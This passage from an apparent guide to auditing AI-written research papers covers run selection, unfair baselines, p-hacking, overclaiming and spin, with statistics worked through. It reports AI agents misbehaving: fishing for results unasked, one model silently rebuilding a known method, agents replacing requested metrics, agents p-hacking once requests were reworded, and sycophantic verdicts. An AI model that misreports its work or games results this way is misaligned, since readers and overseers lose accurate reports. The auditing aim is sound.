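Epoch's checks confirmed very little of the claimed progress. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. That drop includes the correction for training time, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reruns alone. Even the remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

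Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention.

These few agents, all working on one task, show that an agent may fish for results without being asked, but not how often agents do so. They had a score to beat and a large computing budget, as AI scientist systems usually do.

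Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates scores more than picking one run for all of them. Suppose a system runs a method ten times on five datasets, and the scores on each dataset vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, independently of the other datasets. Taking the best score on each dataset raises the average by 1.54 points. Taking the single run with the best average raises it by only 0.69 points (1.54 divided by the square root of five), because luck partly cancels out across the datasets. Picking separately also produces a row of scores that no single trained model achieved. This is rarely visible in the manuscript, but a reader can check the records to see whether every number in the row came from the same run and checkpoint.

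### Baselines and how well the system tuned them

A system can also make its method look better by comparing it with a weak baseline. It might choose an old baseline when a stronger one exists, train the baseline for less time than the new method, or tune the new method while leaving the baseline on default settings.

Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an equally good baseline. Suppose the two methods are equally good, the settings make no difference to either, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.52, as the invented baseline's do. If a system tries 20 settings for its own method and keeps the best score, that score will on average be about one point above the mean (1.87 × 0.52). If it runs the baseline only once, the baseline's expected score is the mean, so the new method will on average appear about one point better. If settings do matter, the gap will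 usually be larger, because the new method also benefits from tuning and the baseline doesn't.

The manuscript should state whether the system ran the baselines or copied their scores from earlier papers. A reader can compare each baseline's score with the score in its original paper on the same dataset. If the baseline scores several points lower in the machine-written paper, poor tuning is a likely reason, although a different data split or a smaller model could also explain it. A statement such as "we tuned all methods" means little without the number of settings tried for each.

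A reader can use the records to count the configurations the system ran for each method and add up the training time. In Sol's case, training time alone made a large difference to a fair comparison.

Luo and colleagues gave the systems their baseline scores, so their tests can't show whether AI scientist systems choose or tune baselines unfairly.

### Datasets and benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard dataset with an agreed way of scoring methods on it. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline, and so has an even chance of winning on any benchmark. If the system names four benchmarks in advance, the chance that the method wins on all four is one in 16, or about 6%. If the system tries 20 benchmarks and then reports four that the method won on, the chance of finding at least four wins to report is 99.9%.

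Luo and colleagues gave the systems this kind of choice by asking them to pick four benchmarks from 20 versions of the coloured-shapes task. The versions ranged from very easy to very hard, and the researchers gave them meaningless five-letter names in a random order. They showed the best existing score beside each name, and these scores were higher for easier versions.

Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks without regard to difficulty, taking the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs that made a choice. The AI Scientist tended to choose easy benchmarks. When the prompt included existing scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% when the team removed those scores. These figures cover only the roughly one third of its 1,000 research plans that named any benchmark.

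Both systems chose their benchmarks before running any experiments, so neither was picking ones on which its own method had already won. The AI Scientist's preference still matters, because a paper that tests only on easy data will report high scores and give a poor idea of how the method performs on hard data.

The team also checked whether the systems trained on test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had memorised the flipped labels during training. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of its 20 runs, scoring 71.0% where the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist exceeded it in five of its 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them.

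These cases all came from the partial and made-up datasets mentioned earlier, not from training on test data. In the logs of one Agent Laboratory run, the stated reason for using such a dataset was faster training or prototyping, so a result of this kind may come from trying to save time rather than looking for a good score.

A reader can sometimes detect by arithmetic that a test set was smaller than the paper claims. Accuracy on 10,000 examples changes in steps of 0.01 percentage points, while accuracy on 500 examples changes in steps of 0.2. If a paper claims 10,000 test examples and reports scores to two decimals, but every score is a multiple of 0.2, the system probably used fewer. Rounding can hide this pattern. A reader who has the records can check how many examples the evaluation code loaded and from which file.

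### Metrics and repeated significance tests

One run can produce many metrics, such as accuracy, several weighted forms of accuracy and training time, and a method that does nothing useful may beat the baseline on one of them by chance. This risk is easiest to calculate for significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. When there is no real difference, each test therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive.

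The chance that *m* independent tests all avoid a false positive is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^*m*:

| Tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

For the five-seed example, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.9, so the 0.1-point difference is far from significant. But suppose the two methods are equal and the system repeats the comparison on five datasets with four metrics each, for a total of 20 tests. If the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one came out significant, and about a 40% chance that at least one significantly favoured the new method. A paper could report that one comparison with a correct p-value and leave out the other 19.

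Metrics computed from the same runs tend to rise and fall together, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than 64%, though still above 5% unless the metrics are perfectly correlated. The Bonferroni correction is a simple safeguard that divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. A reader can apply the correction only if the paper or the records give the number of tests.

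Luo and colleagues tested whether AI scientist systems choose the metric that gives the better result. They invented two equally reasonable metrics, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They could lower the score on either metric by flipping selected test labels. They named both metrics in the prompt, and a system that selected for results would report the one with the higher score.

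Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the metrics. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the flipped labels made it the worse of the two. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist often reported both, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and used another measure, such as its training loss. The team found no evidence that either system picked metrics for their results. Replacing the requested metric is still a serious fault, because the new number can't be compared with the existing score.

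A reader can find metrics omitted from a manuscript by comparing those in the results section with those named in the introduction and method, and with those that earlier papers on the same benchmark use. The result files often contain the omitted metrics, because evaluation code tends to save every metric it calculates.

### Whether language models search for significant results

P-hacking means trying one analysis after another and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Each choice in an analysis can be reasonable on its own. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists some of these choices: which data to include, how to code the variables and which test to run.

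Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how easily agents can use this freedom. They gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both agents could decide whom to include, what to adjust for and how to measure depression, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

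Each agent reached the conclusion it was asked for. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower, p = 0.0006). The second found practically no change (p = 0.855).

The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The first agent reported its estimate for ten units of vitamin D, and the second for one unit. On the same scale, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise and could not have ruled out the link the first agent reported. A reader who saw only "significant" and "no evidence of an association" would miss this. The link is also tiny on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

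Similar requests come up in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. In several sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing the days with unfavourable results. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result. Checking each of the four separate weeks in a four-week test gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive, and checking all 22 overlapping seven-day periods raises that chance further. An analyst's time used to limit such searches, but an agent can run another comparison with little extra work.

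The same paper cites an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents refused to p-hack but complied when the request was reworded. One user of the A/B testing agent tried something similar. After noticing that removing a date would make the result significant, the user asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it.

The wording of a prompt can also change which results an agent reports. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post on OpenAI's Codex agent, summarises a study in which Codex judged whether published social science findings could be reproduced. A prompt that hinted at confirmation raised its accuracy on reproducible findings from 62.1% to 74.1%, but lowered it on irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. This pattern would be expected if the prompt made Codex more likely to judge any finding reproducible, without improving its ability to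 tell which ones were. In a companion study, according to the post, such a prompt raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%, although the agent's statistical analysis stayed the same.

In all of these cases, someone asked for a particular result or hinted at one. These cases show that agents will help a person who wants a significant finding, but InnovationEval remains the better evidence of what agents do unasked. The distinction matters less than it seems for a machine-written paper, because the system's own prompts can contain such a request, such as an instruction to demonstrate an improvement over the baseline.

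Run records can also miss choices that depended on the data. An agent may look at the data, run one analysis and stop, leaving no sign of a search in the logs, even though it might have chosen a different analysis if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths", a phrase that *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) borrows for AI agents. It is hard to find out what else a human analyst might have done, but a reader can run an agent many times on the same data and see how widely the conclusions vary.

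### Auditing with and without the run records

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting their four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check for the fault using the paper alone, and then using the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
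|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Use of test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection of runs | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than guessing overall when it had only the paper. With the records, it caught 67% of the cases of post-hoc selection, up from 32%, with almost no change in false alarms.

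The comparison probably overstates the advantage for some faults. The systems rarely or never misused metrics or trained on test data, so the team planted many of those faults by hand. For training on test data, they describe changing the code and updating the logs to match, but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, an auditor could not have found the fault in it. This is less of a problem for the figures on post-hoc selection and benchmark choice, since those faults occurred in the systems' own work.

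An auditor of this quality would also produce mostly false alarms where faults are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a given fault, the auditor would, at the overall rates, catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only about 22% of its warnings would be correct. It can help a person decide which papers to check, but someone still has to read the logs. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code.

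### When a search is legitimate

Trying many variants and keeping the best isn't dishonest, and most progress in machine learning happens this way. Researchers set aside validation data for this purpose. A system can try 20 settings, compare them on the validation data, fix its choice, and then measure the chosen version once on test data that played no part in the search. Picking the best setting this way inflates its validation score but not its test score.

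In the invented example, a fair check would rerun the new method and the baseline with new seeds, and on new images if the system had already used the test set to choose. The best forecast for the new method's mean in that rerun is 71.6, not 73.9, and the gain would probably shrink to almost nothing. A method that was really two points better would likely keep most of its lead.

Disclosing the selection is less useful if the paper doesn't also confirm the result. Readers who see "best of 20 runs" know the score was selected, but they can't correct it unless they also know how much the runs vary. The system also has to confirm its choice in a single attempt. If it gets a poor score on the test data and goes back to searching, the test data has become part of the search. The records show how often the code evaluated a model on the test data.

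Picking the best run can be right when the aim is to produce one good model. If the invented test set had 10,000 images, most of the spread between seeds would reflect real differences between the trained networks, and the 73.9% network would probably stay above 73% on new images. "This trained model reaches about 73.9%" could then be a reasonable claim about that network, but not about the method.

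Fa and Culjak argue that an agent able to produce an analysis supporting a claim with almost no effort can try to refute the claim just as easily, so a paper has little excuse for omitting such attempts. They point to POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail, and combine the results in a way that limits false positives. But POPPER works on existing databases, and Fa and Culjak maintain that a claim about nature also needs new experiments.

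Researchers normally guard against p-hacking by preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. But fresh data can be hard to obtain when a language model does the measuring, for instance by sorting thousands of existing comments into friendly and hostile ones. A researcher could quietly try several prompts on those comments, find one that gives a significant result and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes committing to the analysis before the next model comes out, then running it on that model. Nobody can have tried the plan on a model that does not yet exist, but a different result might reflect the change of model rather than a fault in the original finding.

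## Comparing the abstract and conclusions with the results

A paper can disclose every run and still overclaim in its abstract, which is often the only part people read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly journal articles stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts and conclusions tended to make stronger claims than discussions. An abstract and a conclusion that agree may therefore both overclaim, so a reader has to compare both with the results.

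### Listing the claims and finding their evidence

The comparison starts with a list of every claim in the abstract and conclusion. A sentence that makes two claims needs two entries. In "Our method improves accuracy by 2.4 points and generalises across datasets", a table might support the first claim while nothing in the paper supports the second.

The reader notes which table, figure or passage bears on each claim. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), which tests how well language models connect claims with evidence, tells the models not to count anything from the abstract or introduction as evidence. Otherwise a search for evidence would often return the same claim in other words.

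A claim in the abstract or conclusions is unsupported if the body of the paper has no evidence for it. Finding the same number in the results isn't enough, because the number may be misattributed. Of the 53 unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues identified in agents' papers, 47 were misattributions. The reader therefore needs to check the row, column and caption as well as the value.

The reader then compares each claim with its evidence on size, certainty, generality, cause and comparison. All the wordings below describe the invented example:

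| Dimension | What to ask | Wording the data support | Overclaimed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Is the effect as large as the claim? | "Mean accuracy differed by 0.1 points." | "Accuracy improves by 2.4 points." |
| Certainty | Could chance explain the result? | "We found no clear difference in five runs of each method." | "We establish that the new method is more accurate." |
| Generality | Which data and models did the experiment cover? | "On this dataset, with this network, the two methods scored about the same." | "The new method improves image classification." |
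| Cause | Did an experiment change the supposed cause? | "Scores varied more between seeds with the new method." | "Scores varied more because the new method explores more solutions." |
| Comparison | What did the method compete against? | "We compared the method with one baseline." | "The method outperforms existing approaches." |

How certain a claim sounds often depends on a single verb. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score claims in machine-learning papers from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), given evidence from the same paper. They then wrote several versions of one claim, about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move during training, and scored each against the same evidence. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained measurements and plots but no proof. A more limited version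 beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The training scores came from other language models, which agreed fairly well with two human raters on a sample of 30 claims. Such scores can help readers decide which sentences to check first.

Research on AI often generalizes too far. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of papers evaluating AI go from a finding about a particular model to a claim about AI as a whole. But narrow evidence is enough for a narrow claim. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) told the people labelling their 96 research conclusions not to count a conclusion about one benchmark as weak just because nobody had tested it elsewhere, as long as its wording stayed within what the benchmark measured.

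A language model doing the comparison may be too cautious. Fu and colleagues asked three models whether the evidence for each conclusion was moderate or weak. When the models could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", their average F1 score against the human labels fell from 0.53 to 0.22. The fall exaggerates the problem, since the human labels included only "moderate" and "weak". Even so, a checker is likely to flag some claims that are already suitably limited.

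Causal claims need particular care because an ablation supports less than it seems to. If removing a component lowers accuracy, the result supports the claim that the component contributed to accuracy in that setup. Explaining how it helped requires further evidence.

### Checking a claimed gain of 2.4 points

Suppose the abstract of the invented paper says, "Our method improves accuracy by 2.4 points." The evidence is the table of ten runs, where the means differ by only 0.1 points.

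The next question is how far that difference might be from the true one. The Welch interval given earlier answers this without assuming that both sets of scores vary equally. Calculating it takes five steps:

1. Square each standard deviation and divide by the number of runs. This gives 2.445 / 5 = 0.489 for the new method and 0.275 / 5 = 0.055 for the baseline.
2. Add the two and take the square root to get the standard error of the difference: √0.544 = 0.738.
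3. Calculate the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information the runs give about the spread. Here they are 0.544² / (0.489² / 4 + 0.055² / 4) = 4.9.
4. Look up the multiplier for a 95% interval in the t-distribution. With 4.9 degrees of freedom it is 2.59, compared with 1.96 for a very large number of runs.
5. Multiply it by the standard error: 2.59 × 0.738 = 1.91. The interval is 0.1 ± 1.91, or about −1.8 to +2.0 points.

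The claimed gain of 2.4 points lies outside this interval, so the data are hard to reconcile with a true average gain that large. The interval also includes zero, so the data do not support even the weaker claim "improves accuracy".

The data would support this sentence in the abstract: "Over five seeds on this dataset, the new method averaged 71.6% accuracy and the baseline 71.5% (difference 0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to 2.0), so these runs do not show which method is more accurate."

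Writing "matches the baseline" instead would require setting in advance the largest difference that doesn't matter, then showing that the whole interval falls within that range. If the range were half a point either way, narrowing the interval enough would take more than 40 runs of each method at the current spread. Establishing a gain as small as 0.1 points would take at least 1,000 runs of each.

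### How language models broaden other people's findings

An AI scientist system has to compress its results into an abstract, and language models tend to broaden findings when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad statement:

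- **A general statement with no quantity.** One trial found that specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.
- **The present tense.** A study reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which extends the result beyond the people in the study.
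- **A recommendation.** An abstract described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet for patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

General statements that don't specify a quantity also leave readers to infer how widely they apply. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements differently.

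Across all ten models, the odds that a summary contained at least one of these broad statements were twice the odds for the original abstract. The results varied greatly between models. The table gives the share of texts with a broad statement for the 100 medical abstracts, with a plain request for a summary and with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
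|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad statement (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The evidence is not overwhelming, since the p-value of 0.02 was only just below the study's threshold of 0.025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with the instruction. Nobody has established the cause. Telling the models to work step by step instead made no significant difference.

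Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad statement were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether the broader statement was true. Some of the changes they counted, such as shifts to the present tense, are mild, since scientists often describe established results that way. More importantly for machine-written papers, the models were summarising other people's work. An AI scientist system describes its own experiments, often with instructions to produce a publishable paper, and the study can't show whether that makes overgeneralisation more or less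 likely.

### Newer tests of certainty

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models change how certain a finding sounds, for example by turning "may cause" into "causes". Five mostly small models paraphrased single-sentence scientific findings or rewrote them as news. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. People often disagree about such judgements, but GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement more closely than a typical individual did.

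Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded, depending on the model. Across both tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two were roughly balanced. The bias was stronger on 500 complete academic abstracts, where increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues did not validate their judge against people for that longer task, so the sentence results are more reliable.

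When rewriting findings as news, larger models differed in whether they more often raised or lowered the certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 31.7% of cases and lowered it in 24.0%, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15.1% and lowered it in about 31%.

Instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of paraphrases that changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average bias nearly disappeared, but many paraphrases were still wrong.

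Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the least random setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad statements, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. The two studies measured different faults in different models, so neither result justifies a general rule about which temperature to use.

*SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" became 22.8% less common in published abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into wide use, while assertive wording stayed about the same. This fits the pattern of rising certainty, but the timing alone can't prove that language models caused the decline.

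OpenAI's latest models can also err by understating claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 human-written paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

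The models' revisions depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added more unsupported caveats than the original paragraphs contained. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra retracted claims as often as it did for peer review. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite, although their models were summarising studies rather than revising paragraphs.

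Many of GPT-6 Astra's changes were improvements. Two PhD students took a sample of rewrites in which the model had tried to address a reviewer's likely concerns and compared them with the full papers. Of the 48 changes to claims, both students considered 28 justified and 10 unnecessary. The justified changes included those to all 20 claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper. But of 60 caveats that GPT-6 Astra and two other models had added, both students found 36 redundant. Cautious wording therefore doesn't show that someone has checked the claim, and a reader should compare a hedged abstract with the results as carefully as a confident one.

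### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

Those tests all used findings from human researchers. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, examined what agents concluded from experiments they had run themselves. The agents used a physics simulation of a light sensor embedded in ice. Their task was to find out whether the arrival times of photons at the sensor could distinguish muons from electrons. (A muon is a heavier relative of the electron.)

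A muon travels in a long straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle. The short stretch of its path whose light points at the sensor produces a sharp early burst, followed by a few late photons. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first is a good way to tell the two apart. In one set of runs 10 metres from the sensor, this share averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The standard deviation of the arrival times is almost the same for both particles at 10 metres and separates them only farther away.

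Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, five times with each of four prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted it once per prompt. Eulig then looked for cases of "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism", in which he could reproduce the agent's result from its own data, but the agent's explanation either contradicted those data or extended to conditions that the data did not support.

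| What the prompt contained | Claude Opus 4.6 | Both Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the simulator | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and five compulsory steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The correct measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two suggested measures, with a false hint about one | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

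The three Claude cases with the open question share one mistake. Each agent measured the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of an event's own time range. At 10 metres this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The difference was real and repeatable, but the agents wrongly concluded from it that electrons produce a more concentrated burst of early light. A typical electron event contained about eight times as many photons as a typical muon event, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. These stretched the time range, so most of the other photons fell into its first quarter. Muons have the stronger early burst when the same data are analysed with the one-nanosecond measure.

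These agents never calculated the one-nanosecond share, so they did not ignore a contradicting number. They correctly stated that their measure worked less well at longer distances. Checking whether their claims were too general would have revealed no problem, but checking the cause they claimed would have.

In the fourth Claude case, the numbers that contradicted the agent's explanation were in its own table. The prompt falsely suggested that more of an electron's light arrives early, and all five agents given this hint tested and rejected it. One then chose the standard deviation as its preferred measure, explaining that a muon's long path spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its table, the standard deviation at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely above the 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the one-nanosecond measure as unreliable, although its table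 had muons ahead at all three distances. An agent that corrects someone else's mistake may still not check its own explanation as carefully.

With the compulsory steps, none of the five Claude agents made the error, but four of them dropped photon timing and used something else, such as the number of photons. Both Gemini models made the error. When the prompt included the correct measure, all five Claude agents used it successfully and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where too few photons reached the sensor. When given only the open question, none of the five chose that measure.

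Eulig's study is small, covering one simulation and five attempts per prompt, with a single attempt per prompt for each Gemini model. Eulig also classified all 28 attempts alone, after they had finished, so we don't know whether a second person would have agreed. The counts of 4 in 20 and 3 in 8 show that agents can make this mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in machine-written papers.

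### Testing an explanation under changed conditions

Eulig proposes a simple test for explanations of this kind. The reader works out what the explanation predicts under a condition that was not used to support it. The prediction must have a direction, such as "electrons will have the wider spread". The reader then looks for data from that condition, or runs the experiment again, and checks whether the prediction holds.

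With the five compulsory steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that light from electrons is more spread out than light from muons at every distance tested. Its own data gave these standard deviations, in nanoseconds:

| Distance from the sensor | Electrons | Muons | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 5.68 | 4.73 | Yes |
| 20 metres | 9.10 | 10.25 | No |
| 25 metres | 6.61 | 8.84 | No |

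No new experiment was necessary, because the agent had already produced the data that contradicted its claim. The test caught four of the seven faulty explanations. It missed the three from the open question, which Eulig detected by calculating the one-nanosecond measure on the same data. That second check works only if someone already knows a better measure, so it is little help with a new discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so their combined score of seven out of seven doesn't show how well they would work on new papers.

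Passing the test doesn't prove an explanation right, since a wrong explanation can lead to correct predictions. A failure can also be due to chance. Eulig compared the standard deviations for the two particles in 25 runs at 10 metres, and the order was reversed in 10 of those runs. One of the four failures the test detected was probably a fluctuation of this kind, because the predicted order returned when Eulig combined data from many runs. The reader should therefore repeat the experiment several times under the new condition and calculate an interval for the difference, as in the accuracy example.

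Suppose a machine-learning paper reports a real gain in accuracy and attributes it to the method stopping the network from memorising the training images. Memorising is usually a bigger problem when there are fewer images, so if the explanation is right, the gain should be larger on a smaller training set. A reader with the code could train the new method and the baseline on a quarter of the images, with several seeds each. If the gain shrank or disappeared, the original accuracy result would still stand, but the paper would need a different explanation for it.

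## Recognising a failed experiment presented as a success

Many ideas in machine learning don't work, so a system that writes a paper about every idea it tests will often have a null or negative result to describe. Three of the four autonomous projects in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* failed, and one recurring fault was "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures". A reader can catch a claim that the data contradict by comparing the abstract with the results. But if a paper's claims all fit the data and it leaves out that the original idea failed, the reader also has to find out what the experiment was supposed to show.

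### How authors of clinical trials spin null results

A clinical trial normally names a primary outcome in advance, such as survival after one year, and succeeds or fails on that outcome. To study spin, Boutron and colleagues (2010) took 72 published reports of randomised trials that found no statistically significant difference in the primary outcome, then looked for wording or emphasis that suggested success anyway. They found it in 49 of the abstracts (68%) and 44 of the main texts (61%), according to *“Spin” in wound care research*, a later study of the same problem. In their account, spin can come from ignorance or unconscious bias as well as dishonesty.

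Their classification lists the ways authors present a failed experiment as a success. The left column below follows the version in *Study Design and Quality of Reporting of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of trials of chronic hives treatments. The right column gives a counterpart for machine learning.

| Strategy in a trial report | Counterpart in a machine-learning paper |
|---|---|
| Focus on a significant secondary outcome | Accuracy did not improve, so the abstract reports training speed |
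| Focus on a significant subgroup | The abstract reports the one dataset on which the method won |
| Compare each group with its own starting point | A plot shows accuracy rising during training, with no baseline |
| Claim equivalence because the difference was not significant | "Our method matches the baseline" |
| Claim a benefit and ignore the null result | "Our method improves accuracy" |
| Admit the null result but emphasise something else | "Although average accuracy is similar, our method reaches higher peaks" |

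Later studies of other medical fields found similar rates. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 31 of 59 trials from 2019 and 2020. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports it in 40 of 51 abstracts. These rates cover only trials that failed on their main outcome, so they show that human authors often spin null results, but not how common spin is in medical papers generally. A language model trained on published papers has probably read many examples of such spin.

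Declaring the outcome publicly in advance does not reliably prevent spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* looked at acupuncture trials and found spin in the abstract's conclusion for 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and 17 of the 26 never registered (65%). With a sample this small, the difference could easily be chance.

### Changing the goal or the measure

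Machine-learning papers rarely name a primary outcome, which makes it easy to change the goal after seeing the result. A system might design a method to raise accuracy, find no gain, notice that training finished slightly sooner, and write a paper about efficient training. The usual sign is a mismatch between the method and the main claim. If the paper justifies every component of the method as a way to raise accuracy, and its baselines are also methods for raising accuracy, but the abstract is about speed, the goal probably changed.

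A less drastic way to present a failed experiment as a success is to keep the original goal but present a secondary measure as the main result. Readers can check for this in the main results table. The first column is often the measure the authors cared about most, so if the abstract quotes the fourth column instead, the first may show no gain.

Run records can show whether a paper presents a failed experiment as a success, because an AI scientist system usually writes its plan to a file before it runs anything. Yamada and colleagues published the plan behind their accepted workshop paper. It included tests on two standard benchmarks, on machine translation and on turning questions into database queries, as well as a comparison with rival methods. The finished paper tested only made-up arithmetic expressions. It openly reported that the method had failed, but only a reader with the plan can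 see how much of the original question went untested.

Researchers often change their goals for good reasons, such as when an unexpected result can be more interesting than the expected one. A paper that handles this honestly reports the original goal and its result, then tests the new idea on data that was not used to form it.

### Calling "no difference" parity or robustness

One of the hives trials found no significant difference between two drugs and concluded that the newer drug was "at least as effective" as the older one. A study too small to detect a difference will find no significant difference even if one drug is much better. In a machine-learning paper, the words to look for are "matches", "comparable", "on par with" and "competitive". Each needs the same support as "matches the baseline", discussed earlier.

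Before accepting a claim of robustness, a reader should check that the paper first established an effect that could have disappeared. Suppose an ablation removes a component that the paper presents as its main contribution, and accuracy barely changes. The paper might call the method "robust to the removal of this component", but the more obvious reading is that the component has no measurable effect. Similarly, a method with no effect will produce a flat curve across settings, which may look like stability.

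### Presenting an error's effect as an insight

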